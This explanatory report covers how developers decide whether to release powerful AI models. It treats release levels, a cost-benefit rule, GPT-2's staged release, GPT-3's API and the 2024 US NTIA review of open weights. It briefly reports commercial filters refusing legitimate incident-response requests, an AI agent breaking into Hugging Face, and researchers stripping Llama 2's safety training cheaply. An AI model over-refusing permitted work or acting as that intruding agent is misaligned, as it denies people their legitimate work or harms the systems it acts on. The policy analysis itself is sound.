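# Over-restricting and over-releasing powerful AI models, and what access controls cost smaller developers

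## Degrees of release and the two kinds of mistake

A developer that has trained a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) model must decide who may use it and on what terms. The decision is hardest for frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, because the same abilities that help a hospital or a software firm can also help someone plan an attack. The developer may keep such a model to itself, sell access to it over the internet, or publish its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Governments also influence the decision through export rules, duties on developers and, at times, orders aimed at a single model.

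Whoever decides how widely to release a model can over-restrict it, which keeps it from people who would have used it well, or over-release it, which gives it to people who do harm with it. Tight controls are hardest on small developers (start-ups, university groups, non-profits and individuals who build on others' models or train cheap ones of their own) and on countries without a frontier developer. They can also protect the firms that already lead the market from competition. Loose release puts people who never chose to use the model at risk, and nobody can recall published weights.

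### The steps from closed to open

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, whereas public debate usually offers only "open" and "closed". The levels are based on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. One of them, staged release, is a schedule in which the developer releases smaller versions first, or admits smaller groups of users, and watches for harm between steps. The other five are kinds of access.

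| Level | Who can use the model | Who can alter it | Who can monitor its use | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed (Google's Imagen in 2022) | The developer's own staff | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Hosted (the image generator Midjourney) | People the developer admits, through its own interface | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| API, an interface through which other software sends requests (OpenAI's GPT-3) | Admitted users and the customers of whatever they build | The developer, and users where it offers them further training | The developer, account by account | The developer, for one account or for all |
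| Downloadable weights (Meta's OPT-175B) | Anyone with a copy and the hardware to run it | Anyone with a copy | Whoever runs the copy | Nobody, once copies have spread |
| Fully open, with training data and code (BLOOM, from a volunteer research group) | As above | As above, and others can also repeat the training | Whoever runs the copy | Nobody |

A closed model is usually one that outsiders can use only through the developer's service, so it may be in any of the first three rows. An open-weight model is in either of the last two. Developers can also limit a level of access to people they have vetted. This works tolerably on a hosted service, where the developer can cancel an account, but Solaiman points out that it is unreliable for downloads because an approved user can send the file to somebody else. In 2022, Stability AI first offered hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion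 and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

The large break in the table therefore comes between the API and the download. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains that a model is both a file that people can copy and inspect and a tool that they can use remotely. Structured access means letting people use the tool without giving them the file. It needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may do what, through vetting, lists of forbidden purposes, request limits and filters on the answers. The second set stops users from getting around the first by retraining the model or copying its abilities into another one.

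Shevlane argues against releasing only part of a model, using the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers that often gave offensive replies. The researchers published the model but left out the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online had the complete chatbot, and the rest could not generate any text. Releasing a different portion of the file would not have allowed the good uses while blocking the bad ones. A developer that hosts its model has more options. It can, for instance, allow supervised retraining, or run an outside researcher's analysis tool on the private weights and send back only the results.

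Not everyone can use a published model, though. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, distinguish what a developer makes available from what people can use, and they examine three conditions: resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (skills, interfaces, eligibility by age or region) and utility (whether the model handles the user's language and kind of material). They estimate that, at early-2025 prices, the processors needed to run Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B cost $200,000 or more for a compressed version and $300,000 at its original precision, not counting servers. The largest models have since become harder to run. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that the Chinese firm Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for Kimi K3, whose weights it published in July 2026. But a small model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's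 R1 runs on a personal computer.

Expense also keeps out some attackers. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because serving and retraining such models takes money and expertise. This should somewhat reduce the risk from lone amateurs, but not from states.

### Four groups that controls affect differently

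Firms that rent a model need no hardware, but any control on the hosted service affects them immediately. The supplier can change the model without notice, close an account, or stop serving a region. Its filters can also block harmless requests (false positives). A ban on publishing weights affects these firms only indirectly, by removing a supplier they might have switched to.

For groups that adapt open weights, the same ban removes the models they build on. According to Tse and colleagues, such groups run models on site when sensitive data can't leave, work without a reliable connection, retrain models for languages that commercial developers neglect, and study models' internal workings. An API can support some of these uses, but much of the research on internal workings needs the parameters themselves. Unlike API users, these groups have some protection if a policy changes, because copies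 already on their machines keep working.

Groups that train their own models are subject to rules written for developers, and the fixed costs of compliance take up a larger share of a small budget. Following the advice to host a model and keep its weights private also costs money. Shevlane concedes that the infrastructure may be too much for academic laboratories and suggests a shared hub that would host many developers' models and decide on access to them.

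A country with no frontier developer depends on decisions by foreign firms and governments. Regional blocks shut out its whole population, including people no one suspects of misuse, and its ministries have no domestic supplier to turn to instead. Open weights give it a model it can keep, if it has the processors to run it. These groups overlap. A start-up in Nairobi, for example, may rent one model, adapt another and be based in a country with no frontier developer.

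Special access for researchers does not automatically fix the imbalance. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) recommends structured access for academics but warns that such programmes could entrench existing inequalities among research institutions. A vetting office will find it easier to approve a famous university than an unknown one.

Researchers disagree about whether open weights spread power. Solaiman's argument for openness is that only a few rich firms, mostly Western, can build these systems, and so they set the systems' values for users everywhere. Shevlane doubts that publishing a model solves this, because each user can then do as they like with it but has no say over what others do. He adds that those who already have money, data and legal authority often gain most from a freely available technology. An employee, for example, cannot use workplace surveillance software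 on the boss. Both arguments seem right, but Shevlane's applies less to a start-up that would otherwise depend on one supplier. He proposes that public bodies set the terms of access, which would help a country without a frontier developer only if that country had a seat on them.

### A rule for weighing the two mistakes

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, describe the two mistakes as the policies of releasing every gain in capability with unrestricted access and of using fear of frontier systems to justify locking down systems that pose little risk. It is hard to avoid one without moving towards the other. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, because nearly every measure against bad uses also hinders good ones.

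A simple rule puts both mistakes on one scale. Release the model if

B > Δp × L,

where B is the benefit of release, L is the cost of the harm if it happens, and Δp is the probability of harm that release adds to what people could already bring about with existing models and tools. To release when the inequality fails is over-release; to withhold when it holds is over-restriction.

In an example with invented numbers, full release of a model would bring $50 million in benefits but add to the risk of a harm that would cost $10 billion. A tiered release, which gives the public a limited version and vetted users more access, would keep 80% of the benefit and remove 90% of the added risk.

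| Decision | Net value if full release adds 0.1 percentage points of risk | Net value if it adds 1 percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | $0 | $0 |
| Tiered release | $40m − $1m = +$39m | $40m − $10m = +$30m |
| Full release | $50m − $10m = +$40m | $50m − $100m = −$50m |

Full release is the best choice by only $1 million at the lower risk, and the worst by a wide margin at the higher risk. It beats withholding if it adds less than 0.5 points of risk, but beats tiering only below about 0.11 points. Tiering beats withholding up to 4 points.

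Anderljung and Hazell's method gives the same result. They multiply two ratios. The value ratio divides the total harm from misuse by the total value of use. The targetedness ratio divides the percentage cut in misuse by the percentage cut in use (this follows their equation; their text inverts the fraction). They name no cut-off, but the algebra implies that a restriction prevents more harm than the value lost through reduced use when the product exceeds 1. For the tiers in the example, targetedness is 90% divided by 20%, or 4.5. The value ratio is 0.2 at the lower risk and 2 at the higher, which gives products of 0.9 and 9. Tiering is therefore slightly too restrictive at the lower risk and clearly justified at the higher.

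Tiers look good in this example because it assumes the 80% and 90% figures. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers for open-weight release, in which openness depends on context and demonstrated safety. Toh and Jain would have independent bodies place each system in one of three tiers, with weights freely available at the bottom and only vetted, logged access at the top. Neither proposal includes a measurement of how much benefit tiers preserve or how much risk they remove. Toh and Jain admit that weights leak and that some developers will publish regardless.

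### What the arithmetic leaves out

The probabilities are the weakest part of the example. The choice depends on whether the added risk is a tenth of a percentage point or a whole point, and informed people can disagree by more than that. A test can sometimes narrow the range, though a test score is still far from a probability of attack. Before OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it found that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below its closed frontier model on a test of practical biological knowledge, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Leading open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot performed comparably, which suggests that the release added little to the biological knowledge already available from open models.

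Δp also does not show who gains the capability. Commey assumes that while a model is restricted, each group obtains a substitute at a constant yearly rate λ, through theft, purchase from an intermediary or a rival's release. Compared with continued restriction, release therefore adds q × e^(−λt) to a group's expected capability after t years, where q is the model's usefulness to that group. His illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, release adds 39% of the model's full value to the attackers after one year and 50% to the defenders. Opportunists with no other source gain nearly 100%. Withholding the model may therefore do little to hinder a state agency but a great deal to hinder a petty criminal, and it also slows defenders.

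Commey gives a real example of that last effect. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download. The staff who investigated first tried commercial APIs, which rejected requests containing the real attack code, so they finished the job with an open-weight model on their own machines. Nobody ran a controlled comparison, so the episode cannot show how often this happens. But it does show that a restriction can increase expected harm as well as reduce benefit, which the simple rule doesn't account for.

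With several groups in the model, the best policy depends heavily on the assumptions. Commey compared four policies, from controlled access to weights with minimal restrictions, across 2,048 combinations of inputs, and each policy was best in some of them. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations with narrow input ranges and 32.3% with wide ones. He does not treat these shares as probabilities, and he lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long attackers take to find a substitute.

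The second omission is time, which matters because a developer can open a closed model later but can't reverse an open release. Once people hold copies, the developer can no longer monitor how they use the model, cut off an abuser, or make anyone install a fix. Its safety tests are also a poor guide to how altered versions will behave. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from a large Llama 2 model for under $200.

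Suppose the developer in the invented example thinks the two risk levels equally likely. Publishing at once is then worth −$5 million on average. If the developer could first learn which level is true, and publish only in the safer case, the average would be +$20 million, less whatever the delay costs. This is the logic behind the advice in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) to offer hosted or structured access first and to publish weights only after enough time has passed without substantial harm. However, a trial without substantial harm is imperfect evidence, because it shows what people do with the guarded service, not what they would do with weights they could alter. A closed model's weights can also be stolen or leaked, which is as irreversible as publishing them.

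The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that increments of risk that look acceptable one at a time can add up to a large total. For example, ten releases that each add 0.1 points of risk add about 1 point together. The benefits add up too, so the rule may correctly allow all ten releases. It gives the wrong answer if the tenth model offers little that the ninth did not, or if society would reject the total risk however large the benefits.

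Finally, the rule adds up gains and losses as though the same person received both. Suppose that, in the higher-risk case, the developer keeps $20 million of the $50 million benefit and would pay only 2% of the damage. It would expect to pay $2 million, so it gains $18 million from a full release that leaves society $50 million worse off. Liability is also unclear when someone else alters an open-weight model and does harm with it. Commey finds that private incentives can fail in the other direction too, because a firm that earns subscriptions and usage data from a closed model has reason to keep it closed even when the restriction protects nobody. The losses from caution can be just as uneven. The $10 million of benefit that tiering gives up could belong entirely to groups outside the vetted list, who would lose everything the model had to offer under a policy that costs society little.

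## GPT-2 and the first staged release, 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a small San Francisco laboratory, announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version. The model had 1.5 billion parameters (weights) and had learned from the text of 8 million web pages to predict the next word. Given an opening line, it could continue in a matching style for a page or more. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses its staff feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and abuse. OpenAI did not release the full model's weights, the training code or the dataset, but it published a version about 8% of the size.

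GPT-2 is trivial by present standards. It sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and even on familiar subjects such as Brexit only about half of its samples were reasonable. Willison (2024) noted on his software blog that anyone who rented a server with eight graphics processors could by then train the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20. The case matters because OpenAI explained its reasoning and ran studies between releases, and others copied its work while it waited, so there is some evidence on what the delay achieved.

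### The release schedule

In its February announcement, OpenAI committed only to discussing its release strategy again in six months and did not promise to release the full model. It began using the term "staged release" in May, when it published the second model.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | Published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | A technical paper and code for generating text |
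| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample texts from all four sizes and part of the training data |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A report on the release and a template contract for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A detector for GPT-2's text |

The model sizes come from *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own account of the staged release. OpenAI had originally listed the three smaller models at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters.

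Before OpenAI released the larger models to the public, four research groups studied them, at Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. OpenAI negotiated terms with each partner separately. Its standard contract barred commercial use, called for a progress report every four weeks and required partners to send OpenAI manuscripts 30 days before submitting them to a publisher. OpenAI could block a publication only on safety grounds. The contract limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's, a term that a university with a legal department might accept more readily than a small non-profit.

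### What OpenAI measured between releases

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch tested whether readers believed news stories written by GPT-2. In their first round, a person picked out the better samples, as a propagandist might. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, 72% of one group of readers judged the articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. In the same post, OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model and wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

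The second round, in October, had no human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, prompting them with the first sentence of a *New York Times* report on the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program stripped out stray advertisements. Kreps and McCain recruited 200 people per model through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each person read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was from 1 to 4, and the researchers converted the total to a ten-point credibility score.

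| Model | Mean credibility score |
|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | 6.07 |
| 774 million parameters | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 6.91 |

The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant. The full model received more perfect ratings, 19 against 14, but a gap of five people in 200 could easily be chance. Some respondents suspected fake news, but none suggested that a machine had written the story. One reader of a story from the 355-million-parameter model objected that it described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea.

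OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* cites the small gap in credibility between the 774-million-parameter model and the full model as a reason for publishing the full model. This is an argument from marginal risk, since it compares the release with what people already had. But people had the smaller model because OpenAI had published it in August, and that earlier release brought the larger jump in credibility. The final gap therefore understates how much the whole series of releases added. The study also used a single news event and measured belief in a story, which alone doesn't show whether a disinformation campaign would succeed.

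OpenAI also tried to detect GPT-2's text automatically. On a test where guessing would be right half the time, a simple classifier was right 88% of the time on text from the smallest model and 74% on text from the largest. Restricting GPT-2 to the 40 most likely next words made its text easier to detect, and accuracy rose to 97% and 93%. By November, OpenAI had retrained another language model, RoBERTa, into a detector that was about 95% accurate on text from the largest model.

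That was still too low for use on its own. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% or more, because there is far more genuine writing than fake. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them written by a machine, and its detector is right 95% of the time on both human and machine posts. It would catch 9,500 of the fakes and wrongly flag 49,500 posts by real people. An attacker could also make detection harder by retraining GPT-2 on new material. When OpenAI retrained it on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one of its early detectors fell to 76%.

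OpenAI's staff looked for actual misuse by monitoring forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. They found people discussing misuse but no sign that anyone had written code for it, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the discussion to press coverage of the February announcement, so the warning may have attracted some of the interest. The Middlebury researchers showed that misuse was possible by retraining GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts. Each version produced fairly consistent propaganda for its ideology.

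OpenAI concluded in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring public forums could reveal little about states or sophisticated criminals, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The lack of evidence also does not show that staged release worked, because the forums would have shown just as little misuse if the model was too weak to be worth misusing. The period after November is a better test, since anyone could then download the full model. The widespread misuse that OpenAI had feared did not follow, which suggests that the model's weakness was the main explanation.

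### Two students copy the model

In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2* describes how they adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. They rebuilt the training data from OpenAI's description, collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and encoded the text with a tool OpenAI had released alongside its small models. Their copy scored similarly to the original on most of the standard datasets they tried.

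They estimated that training used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google donated, and noted that slower methods would be considerably cheaper. An intelligence agency could easily afford that amount, but a student without a donor would struggle to.

OpenAI acknowledged in its February post that some researchers could reproduce the work. It claimed only that withholding the model would limit who did so at first and give others time to discuss the implications. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-size model. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and other researchers. The delay depended partly on the goodwill of people who could replicate the model, and it ended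 when one such team disagreed with the policy.

Withholding the full-size model therefore worked for about six months against the general public, and for less time against laboratories that could train their own. OpenAI had also made copying easier by publishing a paper and smaller models, and Solaiman and colleagues accept that secrecy was no longer workable after that. Publishing details lets outsiders check a developer's claims, but it also shortens the time for which withholding a model is effective.

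OpenAI then waited about ten more weeks before publishing its full model. It acknowledged that others had released larger language models since August, but said it had kept to its plan so that the community would have a test case of a complete staged release. Those last weeks can have had little security value. Some of the earlier months were more useful, because the partners completed studies and outside researchers could use the sample texts to work on detection. OpenAI also hoped the public would use the time to become more sceptical of what it read, but did not measure whether that happened.

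Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that, after the dispute had ended, people were still downloading the students' dataset nearly 500,000 times a month.

### The criticism and OpenAI's defence

Reactions to the February announcement differed by profession. *GPT-2 kickstarted the conversation about publication norms in the AI research community*, from CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, reports that many machine-learning researchers saw a deliberate attempt to attract media attention, while people working on AI policy mostly approved. According to IEEE Spectrum's *For centuries people dreamed of a machine that can produce language*, some critics also suggested that OpenAI had exaggerated the model's power. The announcement did attract media attention, though that proves little about OpenAI's motives. The Next Web's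 *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* describes coverage that concentrated on the decision to withhold the model and largely ignored the research.

The complaint about academic research was stronger. Researchers could not check OpenAI's results without the model, and the most poorly funded were the least able to train a replacement. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, argued in VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society* that the policy hurt students and academics in marginalised communities while doing little to stop malicious copying. The $50,000 replication supports both claims.

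Cohen added that withholding the model slowed the study of countermeasures more than it slowed replication. He told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that models like GPT-2 were the best available tools for identifying their own text. OpenAI later found that a detector built on RoBERTa, which does not generate text, was more accurate than one built on a GPT-2 of equivalent capacity, which partly contradicts him. Training the RoBERTa detector required samples of GPT-2's writing, which OpenAI had published in May. Researchers could therefore study detection without the weights, but they needed the weights to study the model's internal workings.

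Other critics objected that OpenAI was judging its own release decisions. EFF, a digital-rights group, complained in February that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without giving evidence for them. The August and November reports supplied much of that evidence, but OpenAI still chose the partners, approved their publications and decided when to move to the next stage. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access after an unflattering finding, a protection the GPT-2 contract did not give its partners.

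OpenAI's main reply was that it was testing a norm before one was needed. In its February post, it called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. Jack Clark, its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that developers of far more powerful systems would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Several groups followed OpenAI's example. The Grover team also released its model in stages, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a model equivalent in size to those already available. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staging was of little use for a model so easy to copy but could be useful as a precedent.

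As a trial run, the staged release showed that a developer could withhold a model at first, share it with outsiders under contract and publish it later. It could not show that staging prevents harm, because there was probably little harm to prevent. On the evidence available by November, OpenAI had over-restricted GPT-2, but the effect on researchers was modest because they had smaller versions throughout and the full one within nine months. OpenAI did not have that evidence in February, and a short delay was easier to reverse than a release. Clark has since become warier of this kind of reasoning. Willison (2024) quotes him warning against using imagined future risks to justify present policy, particularly when it gives governments powers they are unlikely to give up.

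### GPT-3 and the move to a paid interface

OpenAI did not publish the weights of its next model, GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. Instead, it launched an API for the model on 11 June 2020. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) remarked that OpenAI had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell one.

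OpenAI gave three reasons for choosing an API, a paid form of structured access. Sales would pay for its research, small organisations could use a model that was too expensive for them to run, and OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused it. By contrast, it said, misuse of GPT-2 would be difficult to prevent once the weights were public. The commercial motive gives some support to those who had doubted OpenAI's stated reasons in 2019, though a firm interested only in protecting a product would probably not have published GPT-2 in full.

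Small developers could now build on GPT-3 without buying servers, but they depended on OpenAI, which reviewed each application before it went live and treated open-ended uses as riskier. The programme for academics had tens of thousands of applicants and began with a very limited number of researchers. In September 2020 OpenAI also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products, which OpenAI (2020) said did not change other customers' access. OpenAI (2021) announced the end of the waiting list on 18 November 2021, 17 months after the launch, but only for developers in supported countries.

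GPT-3 therefore had a staged release too, but each stage gave more customers access, and OpenAI never made the weights available to download. OpenAI returned to publishing weights with its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Open-weight models comparable to GPT-3 took more than two years to appear, while the copy of GPT-2 took about six months. Withholding GPT-3 delayed comparable models for much longer, probably because few groups could afford to train a model that large.

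## The 2024 US decision not to restrict open weights

OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private, but other developers continued to publish theirs, including Meta, which released the Llama 2 family of language models in July 2023. The US government was considering whether to limit such releases, and in October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to consult the public and report on the risks, benefits and regulation of models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the department, received 332 comments and published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, on 30 July 2024. NTIA advised the government to leave open weights unrestricted for the time being and to watch for signs that this should change.

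The order covered general-purpose models that had "at least tens of billions" of parameters and could help non-experts make weapons, automate cyberattacks or escape human control. NTIA left out models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, but admitted that size was a poor guide to capability, since the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several tests.

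NTIA considered only marginal risks and benefits, meaning effects that were larger with open weights than with closed ones, and larger than with smaller models or ordinary tools such as search engines. In deciding whether to restrict weights, it also counted only the effects of future releases, because no rule could recall models already published. Little evidence could meet all of these conditions, because researchers mostly study models that are already out. Proof that a model was too dangerous to publish might therefore appear only after its release.

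### The case for holding back the most capable models

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, accepted that open release had done more good than harm so far. They were concerned about models that might soon help people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They argued that developers should not publish the weights of some of these models, "at least not initially", and that governments should enforce this if developers did not do so voluntarily.

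Their main argument is that open-source software is a misleading precedent. When a programmer finds a flaw in open software, others can usually write a fix quickly, and most users want to install it, so publishing the code tends to help defenders more than attackers. A flaw in an AI model takes longer to study and may have no clean fix. The developer can't make anyone adopt a corrected version, and a person who wants to exploit the flaw will keep the old one.

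Seger and colleagues also doubted that open weights spread power as widely as supporters claim. Outsiders can build products on a published model, but few can afford to train the next one. The original developer can copy the outsiders' best improvements and hire people who already know its tools. Publishing weights also gives the public almost no say in how governments or companies control AI. They proposed alternatives to open weights: staged release, research interfaces, and downloads for vetted groups, with a fingerprint in each copy to trace leaks. They expected developers to favour collaborators who suited their commercial interests, and suggested that an independent body should decide which researchers got access. Small laboratories would depend heavily on that body because they have little to offer developers in return.

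### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, questioned how much evidence there was for the dangers of open models. They set out six steps for assessing a misuse and compared seven existing studies against them. Six were incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks. None of the six could therefore establish on its own that open models had added to the risk, though this did not make the studies wrong. For example, an open model might give accurate information about a dangerous virus that anyone could also find online.

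The table applies the six steps to fake sexual images made without the subject's consent, one of two threats that Kapoor and colleagues worked through in full.

| Step | What the analyst must establish | Faked sexual images |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would misuse the model, and how | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of public figures or people they know |
| 2. Existing risk | How much harm occurs without open models | People have long used Photoshop for this, and a Telegram bot using older techniques produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women |
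| 3. Existing defences | What already limits the harm | Platforms can remove images, and a non-profit coordinates takedowns, but the software is widespread and runs on ordinary computers |
| 4. Marginal risk | What open models add | People can adapt a model to depict one specific person and share it with others who lack the skill to do so, and several real incidents have followed |
| 5. Ease of defence | How well society could respond | Nobody can withdraw models that run on a phone or laptop, but platforms can act against the adapted versions and the images |
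| 6. Uncertainty | Which assumptions could change the result | Laws may achieve little where people share images anonymously or over encrypted services |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerably to this harm. Restricting the weights of future models would still do little about it, because existing models already work well enough. Although this was the misuse with the clearest evidence, it fell largely outside the question the White House had asked. NTIA noted that people make such images with models far smaller than 10 billion parameters, and the order's definition left those models out.

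The other threat was automated searches for software flaws. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low because they knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models this way, attackers already had good tools, and defenders could also use AI. The researchers assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that improving models would not give attackers the advantage. Their judgment covers the models of early 2024 and should not be applied to those of 2026.

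The two papers contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Seger and colleagues compared open release with structured access for models that did not yet exist, while Kapoor and colleagues mostly compared existing open models with the internet and other tools. Llama 2 could have added little risk, and a much stronger successor could still add a lot. The papers do disagree about what to do while the evidence is missing. Seger and colleagues wanted developers to assess the risks first and withhold a model that looked too dangerous. Kapoor and colleagues wanted better studies, and warned against assuming that closed models are safe, since people can get past their safeguards too. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledged that their framework has no way to weigh risks against benefits and can't deal with threats nobody has thought of.

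### What small developers gain from open weights

The clearest saving from open weights is the cost of training. Kapoor and colleagues calculated that training the Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours of processor time, worth about $6 million at February 2024 rental prices. A start-up that builds on the published weights avoids that expense, though it still has to pay to run the model. NTIA added that open weights make it easier for a start-up to switch suppliers and protect it from losing API access to a developer that might cut it off as a potential competitor.

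Privacy needs less proof, because sensitive records can stay on the user's own machines. A closed supplier can only promise confidentiality in a contract.

There is more data on adaptation. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in favour of open release, counts over 38,000 published variants of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. According to *Beyond the Binary*, GitHub hosted nearly 150,000 open generative-AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as a year earlier, with a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. These figures show that many people use open models, but not how much they benefit, because an abandoned student experiment counts the same as a product with thousands of customers.

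Open weights help researchers because a published model stays the same. Developers of closed models regularly retire old versions, and then nobody can repeat experiments that used them. Closed models' filters can also make some work impossible, such as simulating how people behave online, including their use of abusive language. NTIA noted that Meta expected to own 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors by the end of 2024, while leading universities had only hundreds. Weights alone don't close that gap, and researchers also need the training data to answer some questions, such as where a model's biases come from.

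Direct estimates of the economic value of open weights are scarce. *Beyond the Binary* relies on comparisons instead, such as an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national incomes in the long run. Software is an imperfect comparison because it costs very little to copy and run, whereas a large model is expensive to run. There are therefore good reasons to expect open weights to help small developers, but little measurement of how much money they save. NTIA also cautioned that having many firms sell products based on a few companies' models can make the market look more competitive than it is, while those few companies still control the computing power.

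### NTIA's answer and its plan for monitoring

NTIA weighed three policies. The government could restrict weights, for instance through licences, export controls or compulsory staged release. This might keep dangerous abilities from some attackers and foreign rivals, but it would slow research, might push developers abroad, and would not stop other countries from publishing theirs. At the other extreme, the government could leave the market alone or subsidise openness, but it would risk being unprepared if serious threats appeared.

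NTIA chose the third policy, monitoring. The evidence was not good enough to show that restrictions were needed or that they never would be, and a ban would have cut off much of the research that could settle the question. NTIA's judgement was about the situation in 2024. For example, it found that no model existing at the time, open or closed, gave more help with biological or chemical weapons than information already on the internet.

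The monitoring would have three parts:

- **Collecting evidence.** Agencies would support research, encourage audits or require them where the law allowed, and test the best closed models, whose abilities tend to appear in open models within months or years.
- **Evaluating it.** For each risk, officials would choose indicators and a threshold for each. They would also track what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it.
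- **Acting on it.** If an indicator crossed its threshold, the government would consider a response, which might be to restrict the weights or to control something else, such as laboratory materials.

NTIA illustrated the triggers with a grid for a person who uses AI to make a weapon. The cells vary by how much training the person would need and how easily they could get the materials, and each lists options officials could consider. NTIA offered the grid as an example of method, not as proposed policy.

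| Where the materials come from | An average person could do it | A person with a relevant master's degree could do it | Only a person with a relevant doctorate could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Restrict models, materials or the retraining of closed models | Restrict models, materials or the retraining of closed models | Restrict materials or the retraining of closed models |
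| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Restrict models, materials or the retraining of closed models | Restrict models or materials | Restrict materials |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Restrict models, materials or the retraining of closed models | Restrict models or materials | Do nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Restrict models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

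Limiting access to models is the only option in the bottom-left cell because the materials are already under tight control. In most other cells the government has a choice, and regulating a few dangerous materials could burden small AI developers much less than restricting a model they all use. NTIA also expected the information demands of monitoring to be a particular burden on smaller companies.

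NTIA's recommendations were not binding, and NTIA acknowledged that the government lacked the staff and expertise its plan needed. President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The US AI Safety Institute, which NTIA had expected to test leading models, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, and testing for national-security risks remained a federal aim. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further than NTIA in favour of openness. It encourages open-weight models and says that the choice between open and closed release is fundamentally the developer's. It keeps the idea of evaluating models but sets no thresholds for restricting their weights. In 2026, Chinese open models prompted calls for bans.

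### When every release looks like a small step

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk add up, and a marginal-risk test can miss this because its baseline rises with each release. Suppose the public would not accept an open model that scored above 60 on some measure of dangerous ability, and the best open model scores 40. If each release scores three points higher than the last, the seventh reaches 61, yet every developer could truthfully say that something nearly as capable was already available.

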